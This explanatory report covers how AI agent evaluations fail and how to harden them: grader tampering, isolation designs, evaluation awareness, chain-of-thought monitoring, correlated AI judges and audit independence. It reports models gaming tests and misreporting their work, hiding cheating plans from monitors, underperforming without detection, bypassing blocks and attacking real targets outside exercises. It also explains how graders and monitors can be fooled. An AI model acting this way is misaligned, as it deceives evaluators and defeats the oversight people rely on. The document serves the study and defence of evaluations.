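The 50% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. It pools two types of agent, and Atinafu and Cohen report the same 50% for both models. One type may have edited the grading script in nearly every run and the other in hardly any. They also counted any edit to the script as an attempt, even a clumsy one by a small model. Still, when agents could edit the grader, reported scores were often well above the true ones.

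Locking the grader added roughly 25% to 31% to the median running time of ordinary runs, while locking only the test data added a few per cent. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added about 2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra rounds of scoring that agents triggered in ordinary runs.

### CAISI's search of its own transcripts

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI looked for cheating in the transcripts of many agent tests it had already run. The transcripts record what each agent wrote and did. Three AI models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution, and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful one.

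| Test | What the models did | Models and cases | Share of runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench | Looked up a later version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
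| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Achieved the required effect on a server without using the specified flaw | At least five models | 4.8% |

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. According to CAISI, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the tests used to grade their work. The edits had no effect because the benchmark restores the original test files before grading.

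Later models cheat too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked for cheating in hacking tests attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. These figures count attempts, whereas CAISI's table counts successes, so they don't show that cheating has increased. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so an evaluator cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating.

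CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. But agents in its hacking tests can install software and reach approved sites, because they had often used the internet legitimately, for instance to read documentation.

CAISI also rewrote its rules. One had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, which kept them from downloading the source code as a human researcher would. The new rule allows such downloads but bans published attacks. Under another new rule, an agent that crashes a server without using the specified flaw fails the task. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the AI reviewers.

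### Common design faults

Wang and colleagues drew on past incidents to write the *Agent-Eval Checklist*, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions cover isolation, handling of the agent's output, AI models used as judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and trial attacks.

Two faults were especially damaging because either can affect every task in a benchmark: the agent and the grader share an environment, or the grader relies on reports that the agent could have written. Designers also leave answers within the agent's reach, let the grader run the agent's output as code, or give the agent permissions it doesn't need. The checklist also includes a warning against quietly leaving crashed tasks out of the total, which can raise a score even if the agent does nothing wrong.

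Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, an AI auditor, and tried it on ten popular benchmarks. It found 219 faults, and for nine of the benchmarks it found ways to get near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. Agents could therefore cheat on these benchmarks, but the audit doesn't show that published scores are false.

A second agent then repaired the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. After three rounds of attack and repair, the rate was below 10% on those four, including two where it was zero. Other benchmarks had more fundamental problems that a patch could not remove, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

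### A procedure for testing an agent

An evaluator can prevent most of these failures with eight steps, though each has a cost.

1. Start every attempt in a fresh environment. This stops altered files or leftover programs from affecting the next attempt, and costs some set-up time. Shared services need cleaning too. As Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Grades the Agent?*, OpenAI's agents had passed notes between runs through a shared software server before the Hugging Face attack.
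2. Remove the answers, so that the agent can't copy them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task whose designers had hidden the reference solution but left the test answers in a readable file. Telling the agent not to look is no safeguard, as *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) points out. Somebody has to search the whole environment, and deleting a project's history also removes information that a human programmer would use.
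3. Restrict network access to the sites the task needs. This makes it harder to look up answers or harm outsiders. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The cost is realism, because a restricted agent may do worse than it would in real use. In a test for dangerous abilities, that could make a model look safer than it is.
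4. Stop the agent and copy its output to a separate machine. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the evaluators save the agent's files and shut down its environment before they start the one used for grading. Altered tools and programs still running in the background stay behind. This doesn't work for tasks where the result is itself a running service.
5. Grade the output there with trusted code, so that the agent's changes to the original grader have no effect. This adds running time, and the evaluator may have to rewrite the tests.
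6. Keep logs that the agent cannot write to, so that it can't hide what it did. They should cover more than the transcript, which according to *BenchShield* (2026) omits details such as which actions the system accepted and how it produced the score. Fuller logs take storage and engineering work. The company running the test can still edit them unless an outsider holds their hash.
7. Test the grader with an agent that does nothing. If this agent scores above zero, the grader is passing work that nobody did. The check costs one short run per task. A run with a known correct solution can catch the opposite fault. Houlamy and colleagues found two tasks, out of 202, whose official solutions failed their own tests.
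8. Have people review suspicious passes, to catch tricks that the other steps missed. This takes the most time. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says that the extra checking delays results. AI reviewers can help choose which transcripts people should read. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, also suggest planting hidden values that an honest agent would have no reason to see. If one appears in an answer, the agent has been somewhere it shouldn't.

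The evaluator also needs a rule for when to repeat a failed attempt. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* allows a repeat only when the equipment failed. Repeating an attempt because the agent did badly would amount to selecting the best of several scores, much as developers did with private variants on Chatbot Arena.

### Separating the test from the verdict

A separate machine is not enough if the agent's code runs alongside the expected answers. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers moved the grader into a clean, separate environment and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code still got false passes in 63% of attempts.

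SplitBench runs the agent's program in one environment and checks the result in another. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that a command can pick every second letter of a text, turning "abcdef" into "ace". The test environment receives the command and "abcdef", runs the agent's program and returns the output. A trusted program elsewhere holds the expected answer, "ace", and compares the two. The agent's code could take over the test environment and report success, but the trusted program checks only the returned letters.

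AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons on the same work. SplitBench added little to agents' working time. The median attempt by Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 157 seconds, compared with 152 under the original system.

The researchers also prepared 429 attacks, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is weak evidence, because the researchers admitted a converted task only after it had rejected its attacks. Free-form attacks are a better test. In one set, an AI attacker could read the grading code but not the answers, and made one attempt per task. It completed 168 attempts and got 42 passes without solving the task, none of them through a flaw in SplitBench itself. The rules barred it from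 attacking the isolation between environments, so the experiment doesn't show how well that isolation would withstand an attack.

The design also has practical limits. Most of the 22 tasks that could not be converted involved requirements such as running services or speed targets. In 87 of the 112 converted tasks from one benchmark, SplitBench still accepts test reports that an agent could forge, though only for checks that existing features still work. Two conversions were also too strict and wrongly rejected seven attempts because the agent's files included a kind of link they did not accept.

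### When the score is a training reward

Developers use similar graders to train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Tampering that slightly distorts a test score can therefore come to dominate an agent's behaviour in training.

Suppose an agent tampers with the grader in 2 of every 100 attempts and always passes when it does, while 10% of its honest attempts pass. In a test, tampering raises its score from 10% to 11.8%. In training, the tampered attempts make up 17% of passes. If each new version copies the mix of behaviour in the previous version's passing attempts, the next three versions will tamper in 17%, 67% and 95% of their attempts.

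Real training is usually more gradual, and the agent's honest work should also improve. But tampering will tend to spread as long as it earns rewards more reliably than honest work. If the agent can't reach the grader, tampering earns nothing and training doesn't reinforce it.

Wang and colleagues warn that models that learn to game evaluations can carry those strategies into other settings. An outside evaluator might then face an agent that has learned to look for the grader, even if her own grader is secure. She should therefore ask where the graders ran during training, and whether the developer checked high-scoring attempts for tampering.

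Isolation is harder to maintain in training. It adds running time to every attempt, and a large training run may involve millions of them. In SplitBench the agent never sees its result, but training depends on feeding the score back. If the same task comes up often enough, an agent could learn from the scores which answer passes without reading the answer file. Varying the tasks would make this harder, but somebody has to write and check the new ones.

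### A protected grader can still be wrong

Of the 42 false passes by SplitBench's best-informed attacker, 33 exploited weak tests that the converted tasks had kept from the original benchmarks. In one task, the agent had to count the units of text in a dataset, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer. The attacker passed without compromising the grader, by submitting a file that contained every number below ten million.

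Three more passes came from programs that returned the right results without doing the work. In one task, the agent was supposed to add statistical functions to a software library, but its code passed the calculations to another library that already had those functions. SplitBench checks only what a program returns, so it could not detect this.

CAISI's highest cheating rate, 4.8% on CVE-Bench, came from the same kind of weakness. The grader checked whether the server showed a specific effect, such as a crash, but not whether the agent had used the specified flaw to cause it. Moving the grader to another machine would not have fixed this. CAISI had to change the rule and check the transcripts for violations.

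Counting both levels of attacker knowledge, Houlamy and colleagues found weak tests in 34 of the 180 converted tasks, or 19%. If an agent honestly solved 60% of the tasks and the weak tests were all in tasks it could not solve, it could score as much as 79% by exploiting them. A customer comparing scores would then choose it over an equally capable agent that scored 60% without cheating.

Running a do-nothing agent through the grader reveals only the crudest of these faults. It would miss the one in the counting task, because the attacker had to submit a file. Hidden tests can catch programs written to pass the known ones, but tests that are too specific may reject correct solutions that their author did not expect.

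Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest spending up to a set budget, such as $10,000, on agents that attack the benchmark, and treating the benchmark as effectively secure if they fail. They stress that this does not guarantee security. A more capable model may find a weakness that earlier attackers missed, so the evaluator should repeat the exercise for each new generation of models.

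## When the tested model shapes its own evaluation

Even when the model cannot tamper with the grader, the grader scores only the behaviour it sees. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test, or because training had taught it to look good to a monitor. The grader may also be the same model or a closely related one, and miss the same faults.

### Recognising the test

During ordinary training, a language model can learn to recognise tests without special software like Volkswagen's, because working out its situation helps it with many tasks. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes write there that a task looks like an evaluation.

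Apollo Research spent three days testing a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

Astra behaved well in these tests. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given its awareness and the short testing period. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo had reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in that model but did not think it could learn much without substantial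 further experiments.

A model can say it is being tested without that belief changing its behavior. To find out whether the belief matters, researchers can edit the model's written reasoning and see what it does next. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes such an experiment on o3, an older OpenAI model. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary tests had therefore understated how often o3 acted covertly.

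An evaluator might try to correct for this by discarding every run in which the model writes that it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises half of all tests. The evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 5.5%. If the model always wrote down its suspicion, she could discard those runs and recover the true 10%. If it did so in only half of the tests it recognises, the remaining runs would give 7%.

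More realistic tests also help. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own internal records, kept each conversation up to the last step, and let Astra continue from there while another model simulated its tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests, but the original records showed it in only 0.76%. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap was about as large when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had voiced awareness. This is better evidence than tests staged to tempt a model can provide, but OpenAI could not exclude awareness that the models didn't write down.

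Awareness can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and in 60 of 499 samples it carried out supply-chain attacks on open-source projects outside the exercise. Astra often considered whether the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the test overstates the danger. But the institute noted that, in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

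In a capability test, a model that recognises the benchmark can look for its answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved search for unintended solutions found three more. In a version with several agents, the search flagged 11 answers. The agents still solved eight of those problems after Anthropic blocked the leaks, so a model that reaches an answer in an unintended way may still be able to solve the problem honestly.

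### Looking inside the model

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators with only black-box access must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects their results. It wants outside evaluators to be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, and to fine-tune it. If a developer has a tool for suppressing evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get it too. Apollo performs such evaluations, so it would benefit from wider access, but Anthropic's work on its own models shows what these methods can do.

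The usual method starts with pairs of prompts, one that reads like a test and one that reads like real use. Researchers record the model's activations for both and average the differences to get a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". A probe measures how strongly the activations point in that direction while the model works. Researchers can also *steer* the model by subtracting the direction from its activations, which should make it less likely to treat the situation as a test.

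Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into text to check whether Claude Mythos Preview knew it was being tested. It found unvoiced awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model voiced it. A newer Anthropic tool showed signs of unvoiced awareness 16% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives a rate of about 29% by internal measures. The figures presumably differ because the methods and samples did, and none is a settled estimate of how often a model knows it is being tested.

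When Anthropic used steering to suppress signals of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, some misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and effects elsewhere were limited, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The same treatment had limited effects on deception and power-seeking in Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

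These experiments show that a model can register that it is being tested without writing this down, and that suppressing the signal changes some of its behaviour. They do not show how the model would behave if it fully believed the situation was real. Anthropic noted that suspicion of a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse. If so, steering removes a defence that would also work with real customers, and the steered results make the model look less safe than it is.

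The results could also be too optimistic. thezvi interprets the Opus 4.6 results to mean that steering reduced voiced awareness but had little effect on unvoiced awareness. If a model behaves just as well after steering, it may be reliable, or the steering may have left its unvoiced awareness intact.

### Training against the monitor

Developers also use a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, because the model often writes down what it is about to do. They could penalise the model in training whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat, but this can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

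Suppose a model cheats in 10 of every 100 attempts and the monitor catches 8 of those cheats. It approves the other 92 attempts, including 2 cheats, so 2.2% of approved attempts are cheats. The developer then penalises the model for the cheats the monitor catches, until it catches none. Perhaps half of the eight cheats it used to catch are replaced by honest work and the other half by cheats it misses. The model now cheats in 6 of every 100 attempts, and the monitor approves all 100. Cheating has fallen from 10% to 6%, but an approved attempt is nearly three times as likely to be a cheat as before.

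In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a model in training was cheating on coding tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to. When OpenAI penalised the model for writing these plans, it kept cheating but learned to leave them out of its reasoning. That July, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere published a position paper calling the ability to monitor written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, according to TNW (2026).

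OpenAI now avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to its announcement in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. The straightforward way is to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that set the rewards, so that they score only actions and answers. But a grader may then reward a cheat that the reasoning would have exposed.

This separation is easy to get wrong. After releasing some models, OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored the models' reasoning during parts of their training. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

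Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then current did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that a model with little control over its reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there.

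Astra has much more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI asked the models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI was "fairly confident" that nothing significant had graded the reasoning directly. In September 2026, OpenAI was still investigating why.

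Astra's reasoning was also shorter and more often left out the evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI told it to underperform, Astra could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect this. Most of these results show what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring, and are weak evidence that it would do so unprompted. They still make a clean report from the monitor less informative, because the monitor would have been less likely to notice a problem.

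### Keeping some tests out of training

A developer that trains a model on a test can no longer use that test to find out how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI therefore built some of its alignment tests after it finished training Astra. In one, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the tested model runs into a warning or a locked resource. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

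OpenAI also planted a *honeypot*, a tempting target outside the assigned task, in some very difficult hacking problems. It designed this test after the attack on Hugging Face, which began with problems from the same benchmark. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test. It did penalise cheating on other tasks, so the result is some evidence that Astra applied what it learned to a new situation.

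But a model can still recognise a test that it didn't see in training. Astra's reasoning on the honeypot problems often concerned how they would be graded, mostly whether they were deliberately impossible. OpenAI says evaluators can treat results affected by such reasoning much like results from a test the model saw in training. A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

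Repeated use also spoils a test. A developer that runs the honeypot test on twenty checkpoints and releases the checkpoint that scores best needs a new test to judge it, for the same reason that Arena collects fresh votes.

### Relatives as judges

People don't have time to read thousands of long transcripts, so developers give much of the work to models, often their own. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was gaming its oversight, and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the simulated coding runs looked real. Given a simulated run and the original, Sol picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

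Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6 that it had used the model to debug the model's own evaluation software. Even without bad intentions, a model doing this work might "fix" a strict check by loosening it, which would let more of its answers pass. One safeguard is to run an older model through the test before and after the repair, because a loosened check would probably raise that model's score too.

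Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how far AI has automated its research. If Claude overestimates its share of the work on a project, the rating will be too high, and a second copy of Claude will probably make the same error.

The best-known worry about such judges is *self-preference*, a tendency to rate one's own work too highly. Anthropic tested for it by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether their ratings rose. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for older models. The small effect in the newer models is reassuring about labels that name Claude as the writer, but a model could still favour text that reads like its own when nobody has told it who wrote it.

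A judge without self-preference can still share the tested model's blind spots. In one set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. Sol was also the monitor, and it caught fewer of Astra's workarounds, which OpenAI thinks is partly due to Astra's wording. A reviewer who found Astra's description natural could approve the work in good faith.

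### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose reviewer A misses a fault with probability pA and reviewer B with probability pB. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability pA × pB. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers that always miss the same faults, the covariance has to be added:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

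If two reviewers each miss a fault 10% of the time and their misses are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.44, the probability that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. Adding the second reviewer then cuts the miss rate from 10% to about 5%, rather than to 1%.

Engineers call a fault that makes two supposedly separate checks fail together a *common-cause failure*. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the engineers' methods to AI auditors. In their model, some faults are invisible to every reviewer of a given kind, and the reviewers miss the rest independently of one another. With the figures above, the invisible share could be as high as 4.6% of all faults. In that case, adding more reviewers of that kind could never reduce the share of missed faults below 4.6%, whereas adding one independent reviewer would reduce it to 1%.

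For a larger panel, the correlation increases the variance of the average error by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of judges by this factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.44 count as 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than 2.3.

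### The panel of nine judges

Ghanem and Al-Bander worked backwards to the 0.44 from a published finding that nine judges carried roughly two independent votes, rather than measuring it themselves. Kohli (2026) measured the number of effective votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the main task, which was unrelated to auditing, the judges read two statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 such pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and took the most common human label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. On a second task, choosing the better of two answers, it was 0.44, which gives 1.99. The back-calculated figure therefore matches the measurement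 from the second task, not the main one.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main task, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But the correct answers on the second task did not depend on a vote, and the correlation between judges was higher there.

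Newer and more accurate judges share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
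| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number measures how much the judges' votes add to one another, so it should not be used to choose the most accurate panel. The three leading models from different companies had the lowest effective number and the best results. Each is usually right, though their agreement adds little to the opinion of any one of them.

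Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether one set was significantly better. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when every judge's vote counted as separate evidence, and in 52% when each pair counted once.

A low correlation does not prove that a panel is good either. The researchers created a set of cases in which judges swayed by answer order failed together. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the panel's decisions became less reliable.

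### Other models, fixed rules and people

The easiest remedy is to add judges from other companies. This protects against a judge that favours its own model family, but does little about errors that judges share. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

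Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. In a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel's majority vote was also more accurate than that of the three leading models (71.3% against 68.0%). In the first dataset, the mixed panel was slightly less accurate because the weak models' extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of their independence.

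A deterministic check, which follows fixed rules and has no trained component, can avoid a model's blind spots altogether. If an agent claims that its program passes the tests, the evaluator can run them. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, an agent approves invoices, and a few lines of code can check that each invoice matches an order and a delivery. Such a check can still fail along with the agent if both read the same incomplete records, or if the same person set up both and misunderstood the task. It also misses whatever its author did not think of, and many questions, such as whether an explanation is misleading, can't be reduced to rules.

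People are slower than models but make different mistakes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people on the same tasks had four to six effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But people also share blind spots, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

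Having people check only the cases where AI judges disagree saves time, but it leaves out the faults that all the judges miss. Suppose two AI judges each miss the faults in 100 of 1,000 faulty transcripts, and their misses have a correlation of 0.44. Both will miss about 50 of the same transcripts, and they will disagree on about 100 others. A person who settles the disagreements will catch the faults in those 100 but won't see the 50 transcripts that both judges approved.

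She should therefore also check a random sample of the approved transcripts. If 5% of them contain a fault she would recognise, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A larger sample would also let her measure how often the AI reviewers make the same mistakes on her own material, since Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 cases. Here too, she should form her own opinion before reading theirs.

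## Judging the independence of a whole evaluation

An evaluator may take no money from a company but use the company's own model to read logs that the company could have edited, so a decision-maker has to judge the evaluation as a whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a scheme for grading how independent an audit is, and Brundage and colleagues propose one for grading how much confidence an audit justifies.

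The label "third-party" is a poor guide to independence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That could include an employee of the same company, who would get 1 out of 3 for independence under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme.

### Three grades and the lowest of them

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

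| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's technology shares with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
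| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider, with a different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records in a hash tree with a witnessed root |
| 3 | An auditor whom a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, with fixed-rule checks that outsiders can repeat | Records from attested hardware, or with a mathematical proof |

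The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the company's own model on the company's own reports, the audit gets 3, 0 and 0, so its grade is 0.

If either side won't say which components it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. A person who repeats a check by hand counts as sharing no trained component. The evidence grade is that of the weakest record the conclusion depends on, so an evaluation with 99 attested transcripts and one essential log that the provider could edit gets a 1 for evidence.

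Ghanem and Al-Bander choose the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one way to get it. A captured auditor will give a pass regardless of the evidence, and doctored evidence can mislead an honest auditor.

### Auditing a procurement agent

Their example is an agent that checks invoices against orders and delivery receipts and flags any that don't match. It can fail in four ways. A supplier's note may contain hidden instructions that stop the agent from flagging an invoice. The agent may miss a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. An operator may rewrite the log of flagged invoices afterwards. Or the agent may secretly coordinate with an AI auditor to hide a finding.

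An internal team audits the agent using a second agent from the same model family, which reads the provider's logs. This audit scores 1, 0 and 1. Alternatively, the company hires an outside firm that uses another vendor's model and checks the invoices against fixed rules, with both sides' systems running in attested hardware. That audit scores 2, 3 and 3.

For each fault the first agent missed, Ghanem and Al-Bander multiply the chance that the audit catches it by the chance that the auditor then reports it. If the fault leaves no trace in the available evidence, the result is zero.

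If 1,000 notes contain hidden instructions and each of two AI agents misses 10% of them, the first agent misses 100. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause that both agents share, so the second agent, the auditor, will miss 90 of those 100. It catches nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so about 5.9 of the first agent's 100 misses are reported.

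If only 5% of misses in the external audit have a shared cause, the outside firm's technology misses those 5 of the 100 and, by chance, about 9 of the other 95, so it catches 85.9. If the firm reports 90% of these, 77.3 become known. The fixed-rule check catches every duplicate invoice and the hash tree exposes every rewritten log, so those faults stay hidden only if they are not reported.

| Fault that the agent missed | Internal audit | External audit |
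|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a supplier's note | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice with altered payee details | 5.9% | 90% |
| Log rewritten by an operator | 0% | 90% |
| Secret coordination between the agents | 0% | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the parameters behind these figures, which nobody has measured, and they warn readers not to quote the results as detection rates for real systems. When they varied the two assumptions behind the 5.9%, it ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% depends on the assumption that the external audit's combination of technology greatly reduces shared errors even for faults that the fixed-rule check cannot settle. Without that benefit, it falls to 45.8%.

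The zeros don't depend on those numbers, but they do depend on the assumption that these faults leave no trace in logs the provider controls. That seems too strict, since an operator who rewrites a log may forget a backup. The calculation also ignores faults that human auditors find on their own, and it has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor could do very well by flagging every invoice.

The gap between the two audits remains under every alternative that Ghanem and Al-Bander tried. But they changed all three grades at once, so the gap doesn't show which improvement a company should pay for first.

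### Testing the weakest-link rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated results for audits with other combinations of grades. The last column below gives each audit's chance of exposing whichever of the four faults it is least likely to find, since a cheat would choose that one.

| Audit | Three grades | Overall grade | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm using the agent's own model family, with tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
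| Regulator's auditor with separate technology, reading provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team with separate technology and attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm with a different vendor's model and tamper-evident records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

The two audits with an overall grade of 1 have the lowest and highest detection rates in the table, so the overall grade can leave out most of what a decision-maker needs to know. The internal team also has a higher detection rate than the audit with a grade of 2, which contradicts the weakest-link rule. This counterexample is weak, however, because under the less favourable assumption that reduced the external audit's rate to 45.8%, the internal team's rate falls to 30.6% and the order reverses.

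Averaging the grades would be worse than using the lowest one. The regulator's auditor misses two kinds of fault completely, but its average of 2.3 would put it ahead of the outside firm, which has three 2s. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated worst-case detection 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the three grades overstated it 16% of the time and ranked the audits slightly better, but understated detection more often than the lowest grade (34% against 23%).

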